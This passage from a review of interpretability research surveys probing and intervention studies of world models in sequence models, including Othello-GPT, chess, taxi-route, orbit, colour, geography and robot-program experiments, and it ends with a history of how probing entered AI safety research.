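| Trained on human games | 5.17 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Trained on random games | 0.01 | 20.4 | 1.7 |

Memorising games can't explain how the model makes legal moves. Li and colleagues trained another version of the model without any games that began with C5, one of the four possible openings, and still only 0.02% of its predicted moves were illegal.

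The nonlinear probe's 1.7% error rate comes from layer 7 of the trained network. At the same layer of the untrained network, the same kind of probe had an error rate of 26.2%. A nonlinear probe could in principle compute the board from a record of the moves, but on the untrained network it did hardly better than a linear one. The trained network, rather than the probe, must therefore have done most of the computation that turns moves into a board state.

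Belinkov had recommended testing such findings by intervention. Li and colleagues did this by flipping one disc in the model's vectors, much as Giulianelli and colleagues had used a probe's error to correct an LSTM's verbs:

1. Run the model on an unfinished game and choose a disc, for example a white one on E6.
2. Change the vector at the latest move to reduce the probe's error against a board on which E6 is black.
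3. Let the model compute the next layer, make the same kind of change there, and continue to the top.
4. Check whether the predicted moves are legal on the altered board.

A change to the model's representation of the board has to be made in several layers because the vectors for earlier moves still reflect the original board. In one example, the layer after the first change restored the altered disc to its original colour.

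Li and colleagues compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the model's N most likely moves, counting both the illegal moves included and the legal ones missed as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the model averaged 0.12 errors when they edited its vectors and 2.68 when they did not. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game could reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59.

This is much stronger evidence than a probing score because the model can't have learned the right moves for the impossible boards from examples, yet its predictions changed almost exactly as the rules require. In the terms used for grammar, the board state is both decodable from the model and used by it to predict moves.

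### Mine and yours

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes could read the board from Othello-GPT when pieces were labelled relative to the current player. Earlier linear probes had used "black" and "white", and their failure had seemed to show that the model stored the board in a nonlinear form. In the version trained on random games, changing the labels to "mine" for the current player's pieces and "yours" for the opponent's raised the best accuracy of a linear probe from 75.0% to 99.6%. A nonlinear probe for black and white reached 98.7%.

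Players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" at one step and "yours" at the next. A probe that reads the disc's colour from a vector recording "mine" or "yours" has to reverse its answer at every other move, which a weighted sum can't do. The new labels also suit the game better, since the rules are the same for black and white.

The linear directions allowed a simpler intervention. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to flip a disc, or the "empty" direction to erase one. Errors averaged 0.10 after flipping and 0.02 after erasing, compared with about 2.7 without intervention.

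They warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a model. When a linear probe fails, the model may still hold the information in linear form, and the label may be wrong. This could be why the structural probe recovers some grammatical relations poorly, since linguists chose those labels and the model may divide sentences up differently. Trying other labels carries the risk that one might fit by luck, but the interventions in Othello make that very unlikely there.

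Nanda and colleagues also found that the board doesn't fully explain the model's behavior. In the second half of a game, the model often had all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than the first one where the probe got the whole board right. The pattern was similar when the probe had to get only 90% of the board right, or only the squares that make the moves legal. Interventions on late positions still worked, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, so the model seems to use the board alongside simpler shortcuts. For example, when few squares are empty, most of them may be legal moves.

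### Chess and human games

These methods had worked poorly on the version trained on human games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that this version had too few games to learn from, and trained two models on 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess. The models read each game one character at a time. The larger one, with 16 layers and 50 million weights, made legal moves 99.8% of the time and won 64% of its games against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program.

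A linear probe identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy on the trained network and 74.7% on an untrained one. The untrained score is high probably because many squares are empty or still hold their original piece.

Karvonen then changed the model's vectors to erase a piece that the model was about to move. Without the change, only 40.5% of the model's moves were legal on the board with that piece removed, mostly because it kept moving the missing piece. With the change, 92.0% were legal. Much of this gain could come from the model avoiding the erased piece, and 85.4% of the moves after the change were also legal on the original board. But at least 6.6% were legal only with the piece gone, such as moves onto its old square. The intervention also made nearby pawns less distinct, so it was less precise than the ones in Othello.

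In games between people, the hidden state includes the players' skill as well as the board, because strong and weak players choose different moves. A linear probe could tell players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Karvonen also averaged the model's vectors over strong and weak players' games and took the difference as a direction for skill. Subtracting such a direction from the larger model's vectors cut its win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding one raised the win rate only to 72.3% in normal games, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. One explanation is that the model treats a random opening as evidence of weak players and so predicts weak moves.

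### A board built from local rules

Othello-GPT could work out the board by a short general procedure, such as following each line outwards from the new disc, or by a large collection of special cases. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04 and colleagues, 2024), an interim report, argued that it uses special cases. Roughly, one rule in the first two layers shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours" if someone has played A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty. This rule gives the wrong answer when B4 or C4 is "mine", and later layers then have to correct it.

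They also found 610 units in the network that respond to particular arrangements of discs that each make one specific move legal. Othello has 1,036 such arrangements. Units in layers 4 to 6 detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly, and over 90% under a looser standard. Switching off the units in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by only 1.5 percentage points on average. Other units respond mainly to the move number, which helps because moves on the edges and corners are more likely to be legal late in the game.

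The report leaves open whether the model also uses a single short algorithm, but its best guess is that the model has only the collection of rules. A reader's comment on the report suggests why a transformer might need such rules. A person updates the previous board after each move. A transformer would need about one layer per move to do the same, because a layer can't use the board it completed for the previous move. Othello-GPT has eight layers for up to 60 moves, so many rough rules that correct one another may be close to the best available method.

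This evidence concerns how the model calculates the board, so it doesn't conflict with the finding that the model uses a board to choose moves. Whether this counts as a "world model" depends on the definition. Othello-GPT has an internal state that matches the board, but it may have no general statement of the rules. Lacking one could matter in unusual positions, where the model's rough rules may fail together. It might also explain why even a model with about 25 million weights sometimes makes illegal moves.

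### Taxi routes and impossible streets

Vafa, Chen and colleagues doubted that legal moves and accurate probes are enough to show that a model has a coherent world model. They trained transformers on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections. Each example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns such as "north, east". One model learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

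Their tests rest on a theorem about systems with a finite number of states. If two routes lead to the same intersection with the same destination, the same continuations are possible after both, so the compression test checks whether the model treats the routes alike. If two routes lead to different states, some continuation must be possible after one but not the other, so the distinction test checks whether the model tells the routes apart. The continuations can be several turns long, so these tests can detect errors that don't show up in the next turn. In the table, 1 is a perfect score.

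| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. But when Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, only 69% of its routes were valid.

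They also drew the map implied by each model's routes, adding a street wherever a route required one. Even for the model trained on random walks, the map had streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over others. For comparison, they took correct routes and inserted errors at the same rate as that model made them. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one, which suggests that the model's mistakes were not just isolated errors.

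A linear probe could find the current intersection more than 90% of the time in models that failed after a few detours, so a good probe result doesn't prove that a model has a good map. But the compression test is very strict, since a pair of routes fails if a single sampled continuation is acceptable after one and not the other. The training data for the shortest-route models also contained no detours. The random-walk model was trained on far more varied routes, and 97% of its routes stayed valid even when half its turns were replaced.

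Othello gives the clearest evidence that training data matter. On the same tests, the version of Othello-GPT trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction. The version trained on human games scored 0.00 and 0.27, although a nonlinear probe could correctly read over 90% of the board's squares from its activations. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each model's own moves, the model trained on human games completed only 5% of games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the model trained on random games.

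So the best-known example of a world model passes a test designed to detect false ones. Karvonen's explanation, too few training games, may partly explain the other version's failure. A shortage of data can't explain every such failure, because the taxi model trained on altered street lengths did badly even with 31 million routes. Variety in the training sequences probably matters too, since random moves and turns produce many situations that sensible players and drivers avoid.

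### Seven more models on Othello

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the random games, every model chose an illegal top move less than 0.1% of the time. Asking for two moves at once raised error rates to between 3% and 6%. Models pretrained on ordinary text usually did no better than those trained from scratch, and often did worse.

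Their results also show why counting legal moves is a poor way to compare what models have learned. GPT-2 had an error rate of 5.6% after training on the full set of human games and 13.6% after training on 200,000 random games. Human games are more repetitive, so a model can make fewer errors with less information about the board.

Yuan and Søgaard say their study provides considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work. Their main argument is that different models learned similar representations. They fitted a map from one model's vectors to another's without specifying which vectors corresponded. On random games, the average similarity after mapping ranged from 73% to 97% across pairs of models.

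The similarity between the models' vectors is weaker evidence than the new study suggests. The models compared were trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games they made illegal moves between about 27% and 38% of the time, so what they had in common wasn't an accurate board. They were also all trained on the same kind of move lists, so the moves alone could explain the similarity. The disc-flipping experiments remain the better evidence. The new study is useful because it shows that learning to make legal moves isn't limited to one small GPT.

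### Orbits without Newton's forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained on prediction had learned something it could use for other tasks, as a scientist can use an understanding of gravity for more than predicting where a planet will be. They trained a model on prediction, gave it a small amount of data for a new task, and examined how it generalised. If it had learned the true state of the system, its answers on the new task should depend on that state.

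They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planets moving around a sun. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

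The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best fitted these predictions in each of five samples of solar systems. It found a different formula each time, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the search recovered Newton's law. They concluded that the transformer had learned separate rules of thumb instead of one law.

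Part of the test may be unfair. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a model given only positions has little evidence of that mass, while the comparison model was given it directly. But this wouldn't explain why the formulas also got the effect of distance wrong.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They gave every board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a model on a few examples, and checked whether different games that reached the same board received the same label. A transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70, no better than one that started from random weights, which scored 0.71. When they trained a model to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the same legal moves as the true one. They suggest that such models recover just enough of the board to find the next move.

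This result doesn't directly contradict the nearly perfect probes on Othello-GPT, though the two are hard to reconcile. The networks in the newer study were weaker, with a legal top move about 90% of the time, compared with 99.99% for Othello-GPT. The tests also measure different things, since a model can use the board to choose moves and still learn a new task from some other feature of its vectors. The newer result is evidence against assuming that a world model found by a probe will carry over to other tasks.

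### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blamed the missing forces on how the orbit model received its data. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word with a random starting vector, so it began with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86, and points on a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. A model with such a poor map can hardly calculate distances, let alone forces.

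New transformers trained on simpler simulated orbits, with coordinates as ordinary numbers, made small errors that built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the earlier positions during training largely fixed this, because the models learned to handle imperfect input.

The model's representations then depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two, R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the first model Keplerian, after the astronomer who described planetary orbits as ellipses, and the second Newtonian.

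The second result is less surprising than it sounds. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_previous + a (Δt)²,

where a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A model that sees only two positions must calculate something like a to predict well. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes, without interventions or the test of learning a new task, so they haven't shown that their Newtonian model would apply the force elsewhere.

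Their study clarifies the argument from hidden states. An ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the future orbit just as well as position, velocity and force do, so good prediction alone isn't a reason to expect Newton's description over Kepler's. In these experiments, Kepler's description led to better predictions. The models that saw more positions predicted more accurately over long periods, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to noise than calculating the force from two points.

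## Space, time and situations in models trained on text

A researcher can compute the exact state of the board in an Othello game. Ordinary text, by contrast, describes cities, colours and events that a model trained only on text never encounters. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argued that such a model cannot learn what the text means. Researchers have since found that the vectors of text models encode quite a lot about the world that text describes. They have had more difficulty working out how much of this information would arise from word associations alone.

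### The octopus and the shehnai

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them:

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of intents. Intents are about things outside language. A model trained on text receives only the expressions, so in their view no amount of text can teach it which intents go with them.

They illustrate this with two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it becomes very good at predicting the replies. Then it cuts the cable and poses as one of the speakers. It manages small talk, but when the other speaker describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, it can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!" When a bear chases her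 and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it can't help.

Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 the bear question, and its answers didn't help either. Current models handle such requests easily, which counts against the claim that skill at predicting text would be insufficient at this point. But many current models don't learn from text alone, since they are also trained on images and on people's ratings of their answers.

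Manning (2022), in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, replied that meaning comes in degrees and arises from a network of connections between a word and objects or other words. Someone who has held a shehnai, an Indian wind instrument, has a reasonable idea of what the word means. Someone who has only heard that it is like an Indian oboe has some idea too. Someone who has only read about shehnai players at the entrance to a house may know cultural connections that the first person lacks. On this definition, Manning has no doubt that language models learn meanings, though often very incomplete ones.

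Much of this disagreement is about the word "meaning", and no probe can settle it. If a probe maps a model's vectors to latitude and longitude, Bender and Koller could reply that the researcher supplied the link to the real world by training the probe on coordinates. But they also accept that models learn "some reflection of meaning", and experiments can measure how much information about the world that includes.

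### Beakers, chests and keys

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether models track a changing situation. They used BART and T5, transformers in which one half processes the input text and the other half generates the output, and trained them further on text from two simple worlds. In Alchemy, people give instructions to drain, pour or mix coloured liquids in beakers. TextWorld is a text adventure game with rooms, chests and keys.

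A probe then classified statements about the situation at the end of the text, such as "the first beaker has 2 green". The probe was linear for Alchemy and bilinear for TextWorld. In Alchemy, it received only the vectors for the beaker's description at the start of the text. Both models process text in both directions, so later instructions can affect those vectors. The table gives the percentage of objects (or pairs of objects) for which the probe classified every statement correctly.

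| Source of the vectors or the guess | Alchemy | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 96.9 |
| BART | 75.0 | 95.2 |
| T5 without the further training | 74.1 | 94.3 |
| Network trained only on the simple world | 62.8 | 81.2 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 74.5 |
| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 74.1 |
| Guess the most common final state | 32.4 | 81.8 |

T5 beat the best baseline by 11 points in Alchemy and 15 in TextWorld. Most of this lead came from its original training on general text, since it did almost as well without any training on the two worlds. But with T5, the probe got every object in a situation right in only 14.3% of Alchemy texts and 53.8% of TextWorld ones.

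Li and colleagues also edited the state in Alchemy:

1. Write two texts with the same opening. One ends by draining the first beaker and the other by draining the second.
2. Run the model on both, and copy the vectors for the second beaker's description from the second run into the first.
3. Let the model write the next instruction, and check whether it makes sense if both beakers are empty.

The edit raised the share of BART's instructions that passed this check from at most 20% to 58%, and of T5's from at most 38% to 75%. The models therefore use something in those vectors, even for a situation that neither text describes. It is less clear what they use, because Li and colleagues copied whole vectors, whereas the Othello-GPT experiments moved vectors in a direction that a probe had found. The copied vectors might record that someone drained the beaker and not that it is empty, and we can't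 determine from this test which they record.

Later work mostly tested models' outputs. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) used a task from Kim and Schuster in which the model reads what is in seven boxes, then up to 12 changes, and has to state what each box now contains. Untouched boxes need separate scores, because the model can copy their contents from the opening description. Results on this task suggested that tracking required at least 7 billion weights and a great deal of training on computer code. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found tracking in much smaller models by using natural stories, on which people also made many mistakes.

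### Colour words

Colour is a useful test because text models are trained without any visual input, while psychologists have measured which colours look alike to people. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared how BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA (which is trained to detect replaced words) represent colour words with CIELAB, a colour space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They placed each word in CIELAB using a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples, and kept the 18 most common names.

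The first test was whether words with similar vectors name similar colours. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, BERT scored 0.26 and ELECTRA 0.25 when the words appeared in ordinary sentences. RoBERTa reached 0.33 when given each word on its own. FastText's fixed vectors scored 0.23, and simple counts of neighbouring words scored 0.11 to 0.17. The match came mainly from broad groups, such as violet with purple and lavender. The order within those groups wasn't consistently right.

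The second test used a linear probe to predict the position of each colour sample, with shuffled colours as the control task. Selectivity, measured in the share of variation explained, was 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA, compared with 0.72 for fastText and 0.70 to 0.72 for the word counts. Abdou and colleagues say that BERT and similar models encode colour "markedly better" than simple statistics do, but differences of 0.04 to 0.08 are weak support for that claim.

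The high scores in the second test may also be due in large part to the survey. For each sample, the probe received an average of the vectors for the names people had given it, weighted by how many people chose each name. A sample that half of them called green and half called blue would lie midway between "green" and "blue", whatever those two vectors were. Even random vectors for the 18 words might let the probe do well. The control task can't detect this effect, because shuffling the colours removes it along with everything else the probe could use. The first test doesn't have this problem. It shows a real but modest match, and fixed word vectors do nearly as well.

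### The way to Rome

If a probe learns where Paris and Berlin are, can it find Rome? Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, tried this with 3,527 cities, using BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Word2Vec, an older method with fixed word vectors. They put each name into sentences such as "He lives in X" for the models that use context. As a control task, they shuffled the coordinates among the cities and then calculated

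error reduction = 1 − (error on real coordinates / error on shuffled coordinates).

A probe with a hidden layer reduced the error by 67% for Word2Vec, 59% for the larger BERT and 42% for GPT-2. A linear probe reduced it by 56% for the larger BERT and 50% for Word2Vec. Average errors were around 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, so the probes could usually find the right continent but could not place a location much more precisely.

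Liétard and colleagues concluded that the models had learned limited geography and that context added little. Word2Vec had a slight advantage in the comparison because it learned from 150 billion words of news, far more text than BERT had. The larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa also predicted locations better than the smaller ones, so much larger models might do well.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

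Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, probed Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They ran the names of places, people and works through each model and trained a linear probe to predict coordinates or dates from the vector for the last token of each name. The table gives results for the largest model, with R² measured about 60% of the way through its layers.

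| Names | Number | R² | Error, ordinary test | Error, whole block held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
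| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The last two columns show relative error. For Rome, for example, this is the share of places that the probe puts closer to Rome's true position than it puts Rome. Guessing gives an error of 0.5. Probes with a hidden layer did hardly any better than linear ones, and asking the model for a place's location beforehand made little difference.

Gurnee and Tegmark point out a way to get such scores from a model with no map at all. Suppose the vectors only record which country a place is in. A probe could then compute

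latitude = Σ_c m_c × (latitude of the middle of country c),

where m_c is 1 if the place is in country c and 0 otherwise. The points would form a good map of the world, but the probe would have learned the positions of the countries from its labels.

To test this, they removed a whole country from the probe's training data and then tested the probe on places in that country. The table's last column gives the average error from repeating this for each country, or for each state, borough, century, decade or year in the other datasets. If the model represented only which country each place is in, the probe would have no basis for locating places in the missing country. The error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, still far below the error from guessing. The probe generally put the missing country in the right direction but not in the right position.

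They call this weak evidence for a map, and that seems right. A model could also record that a place is in southern Europe or near France, which would be enough to locate Spain roughly. In New York, holding out a borough raised the error almost to the level of guessing. The probe did much better on dates, where holding out a century barely raised the error. Most of the held-out centuries fell between others it was trained on, but it could not have filled those gaps if the model had stored only an unrelated label for each century. So the evidence that Llama 2 puts dates in order is stronger than the evidence that it has a map.

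### How word counts produce a map

Neither test shows that the map required a large language model. Writers mention nearby places together more often than distant ones. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier studies that recovered rough positions of cities from word statistics, and another that looked for the geography of Middle-earth in *The Lord of the Rings*. They considered these results weak and limited to a few hundred well-known cities, but they did not test static word vectors on their own, much larger datasets.

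Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out why word counts can lead to maps and timelines. They start from how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, which is roughly

M_ij = log( P_ij / (P_i P_j) ),

where P_ij is how often words i and j occur together and P_i and P_j are how often each occurs. Methods like Word2Vec find vectors whose dot products approximate this table. (A dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds up the results.) Karkada and colleagues then assume that, for words on a timeline or a map, M_ij depends only on the distance between them.

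Here is an invented example with the four seasons. Suppose M is 3 for a season with itself, 1 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. These vectors reproduce the table, apart from rounding:

| Season | First number | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1.22 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| Spring | 0 | 1.22 | −0.5 | 1.12 |
| Summer | −1.22 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.12 |
| Autumn | 0 | −1.22 | −0.5 | 1.12 |

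For winter and summer, for instance, the dot product is −1.22² + 0.5² + 1.12², or about 0. The first two numbers account for most of the difference between the seasons and place them on a circle in the right order, even though the calculation didn't use the calendar.

With more words, the numbers in each vector follow sine waves along the timeline or across the map, and the slowest waves are the strongest. A sum of these waves can approximate a straight line, so a linear probe can recover a date or a latitude from them. The approximation improves as the probe uses more waves, and the predicted squared error falls roughly as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components and D is 1 for a timeline and 2 for a map.

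Karkada and colleagues' predictions for months, historical years and the 48 contiguous US states matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal vectors of large language models. They also deleted every count of two months occurring together. The months still formed a circle, because the use of many other words depends on the season. For example, "ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" appears more with "August".

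Their proof applies only to word vectors, and for language models their only evidence is the close match. Language models also use context. For example, when a sentence makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes more regular from layer to layer.

The map in Llama 2 is still real under this explanation. Cities that are close together share trade, weather and news, so a model that captures how their names occur together has captured some geography. Word2Vec does this too. An R² of 0.91 shows that text contains a detailed map and that Llama 2 has preserved it in a form a linear probe can use, but not that Llama 2 works out locations in a way that a table of word counts couldn't match. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) proposes rerunning published probing studies with static word vectors in place of the model's own. Only the model's improvement over the static score would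 be evidence of more than word associations.

### Does the model use the coordinates?

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe. In the smallest Llama 2 model, they found one whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They fixed its activity at different values while the model completed sentences ending in "was written in 19". This changed the predicted decade for all three works they tried.

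They also set one neuron at a time to zero and looked for the predictions that worsened most. For one space neuron, these included "Europe" after "Mount Etna, one of the tallest active volcanoes in". For the time neurons, most of the affected words were in song and album titles, so these neurons may represent pop music as much as time.

Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of such neurons very strong evidence that the model uses space and time. Editing one neuron and checking the effect on three works is weak evidence for this claim, and it doesn't test the probe's map as a whole. A better experiment would move a city in the model's map and check whether the model's answers about distances, borders and time zones all change to match.

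*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) came closer to this with objects in a described scene. The researchers used probes to find a three-dimensional part of the model's vector space that seemed to hold the objects' positions. When they moved objects within it, the model's answers changed accordingly in 446 of 600 cases. The success rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind".

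If the model used a single map, moving an object backwards should work about as well as moving it forwards. The model may therefore not rely on the front-to-back direction that the probes found. Even the perfect scores have another possible explanation. The researchers added the vectors just before the model answered, so the vectors could have made the word "above" more likely without moving the object.

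Removing information and shifting it can give different results, so researchers need to do both. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) does both for models that must keep track of two timers at once. It separately measures what one plane in the vector space contains about a timer, what remains after removing that plane, and how moving the vectors changes the output. None of the studies described here runs a comparable set of tests on the world map in Llama 2.

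### A robot on a grid

Bender and Koller apply a version of their argument to computer code. They imagine training a model on all the Java programs on GitHub, without any inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run one. They call this test patently unfair because the training data lack what the model would need. They accept that real code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. But they say a learner could benefit from these only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them.

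Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, trained a transformer with 350 million weights on 500,000 examples. Each example showed five pairs of grids, followed by a program that turned the first grid of each pair into the second. The programs controlled a robot with five commands: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. The text never showed the grid partway through a program. By the end of training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new examples.

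While the model wrote a program, probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle. During the second half of training, the probes' accuracy and the share of the model's programs that were correct rose together (R² of 0.82 to 0.90).

If the vectors only listed the commands so far, a strong probe might compute the robot's state itself. To check for this, Jin and Rinard kept the model's vectors but changed what the commands meant, and trained new probes to predict where the robot would be under the new rules. A probe that only interprets a list of commands should learn the new rules as easily as the real ones. The table gives accuracy in percent.

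| Probe | Real rules | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Accuracy fell in every case, so the vectors seem to fit the real rules better than the altered ones. The size of the effect is hard to judge. The largest drops came from reassigning all the commands, but four of the five commands then turn the robot, compared with two under the real rules. That could make its direction harder to predict from any vectors. Swapping left and right avoids this problem, and the strongest probe lost only 1.7 points under that change. This could understate the model's contribution, because the robot's path under the swapped rules is often a mirror image of its real path, and a good probe could convert one into the other.

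Probes could also predict the robot's state two commands ahead. Jin and Rinard suggest that the model represents what it is going to write. However, only the strongest probe did better than guessing that nothing would change, by 77.3% to 75.6%. The prompt also already shows the grids that the program has to produce.

The experiment is good evidence against Bender and Koller's condition on unit tests, since nobody built in a way to interpret the pairs of grids. It doesn't address their example of code without inputs or outputs. Jin and Rinard changed only the labels for their probes, not the model's vectors, so they haven't shown that the model needs the robot's position to choose the next command.

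## How probing reached AI safety research

Many AI safety researchers hope to check a model by inspecting its internal vectors as well as its answers. They assume that training leaves structured, readable knowledge inside the model, which can reveal things the answers do not. The linguistic probing of ELMo and BERT supports only part of this assumption, and safety researchers took many of their ideas from elsewhere.

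### What linguistic probing never tested

Evidence from grammar, board games and maps supports the first half of the premise fairly well. Training lets researchers decode properties that nobody labelled for the model, and interventions show that models use some of these properties.

The second half requires the vectors to contain information that the model's output doesn't reveal, and linguistic studies rarely looked for such a gap. The closest result is probably the grammaticality probe of Wang, Qiu and colleagues, which ranked sentences better than the model's probabilities did. But nothing in those models' training rewarded misleading output about grammar.

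Linguists could check their probes against sentences that people had labeled by hand, but safety researchers want answers to questions that people can't label reliably, such as whether a complicated plan is safe.

Goals and intentions are even further from what the early probes tested. Parts of speech are properties of the text, as is the skill of the players whose chess moves Karvonen's models predicted. Finding a parse tree in BERT is not evidence for or against a model having its own goals or intending to deceive, because those would be facts about the model itself.

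### Two research communities

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, describe two communities that studied language models for several years with little contact. One grew out of language research, and its members were analysing linguistic structure in neural networks by 2016, though many struggled to find an audience. In 2018 they held the first BlackboxNLP workshop, which quickly became one of the most popular at the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The ACL's main conference added an interpretability track in 2020.

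The other community began by studying image models. Between March 2020 and April 2021, Chris Olah and other researchers at OpenAI published a series of posts on circuits, which are groups of connected components that carry out a task. For example, a neuron that responds to curves may feed others that respond to more complex shapes. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affected a model's decision.

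Some of these researchers then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models in 2021. They soon found induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by attending to what followed an earlier "A".

Many newcomers to the second community came from outside language research, or even outside machine learning, drawn by arguments that AI could threaten human existence. They shared results mainly on forums such as LessWrong, and some opposed formal publication because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. The reading lists in popular guides to the field began with work from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could easily miss the earlier probing literature. Many language researchers didn't know that this community existed.

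By 2023 the language researchers were complaining in public. Belinkov wrote that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of relevant work. Jacob Andreas, another language researcher, joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again".

Saphra and Wiegreffe come from the language side of this dispute, but the dates and missing citations they point to are easy to check. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, give much the same account but rely on Saphra and Wiegreffe for it. They add that researchers now often class probing as a mechanistic method, despite its separate origin, and that both communities shared the goal of AI safety. The claim about a shared goal fits the earlier account poorly, since concern about catastrophic risk did much to set the mechanistic community apart.

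OpenAI's "sentiment neuron" is a third source of the premise. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. They found that a single unit tracked whether a review was positive or negative, and that fixing its value changed the tone of the reviews the network wrote. Radford was the lead author of the GPT paper a year later. Saphra and Wiegreffe count the sentiment neuron among the early language studies of single neurons, so it isn't a wholly separate line of work. Still, researchers at OpenAI were connecting prediction with readable internal structure before anyone had probed BERT.

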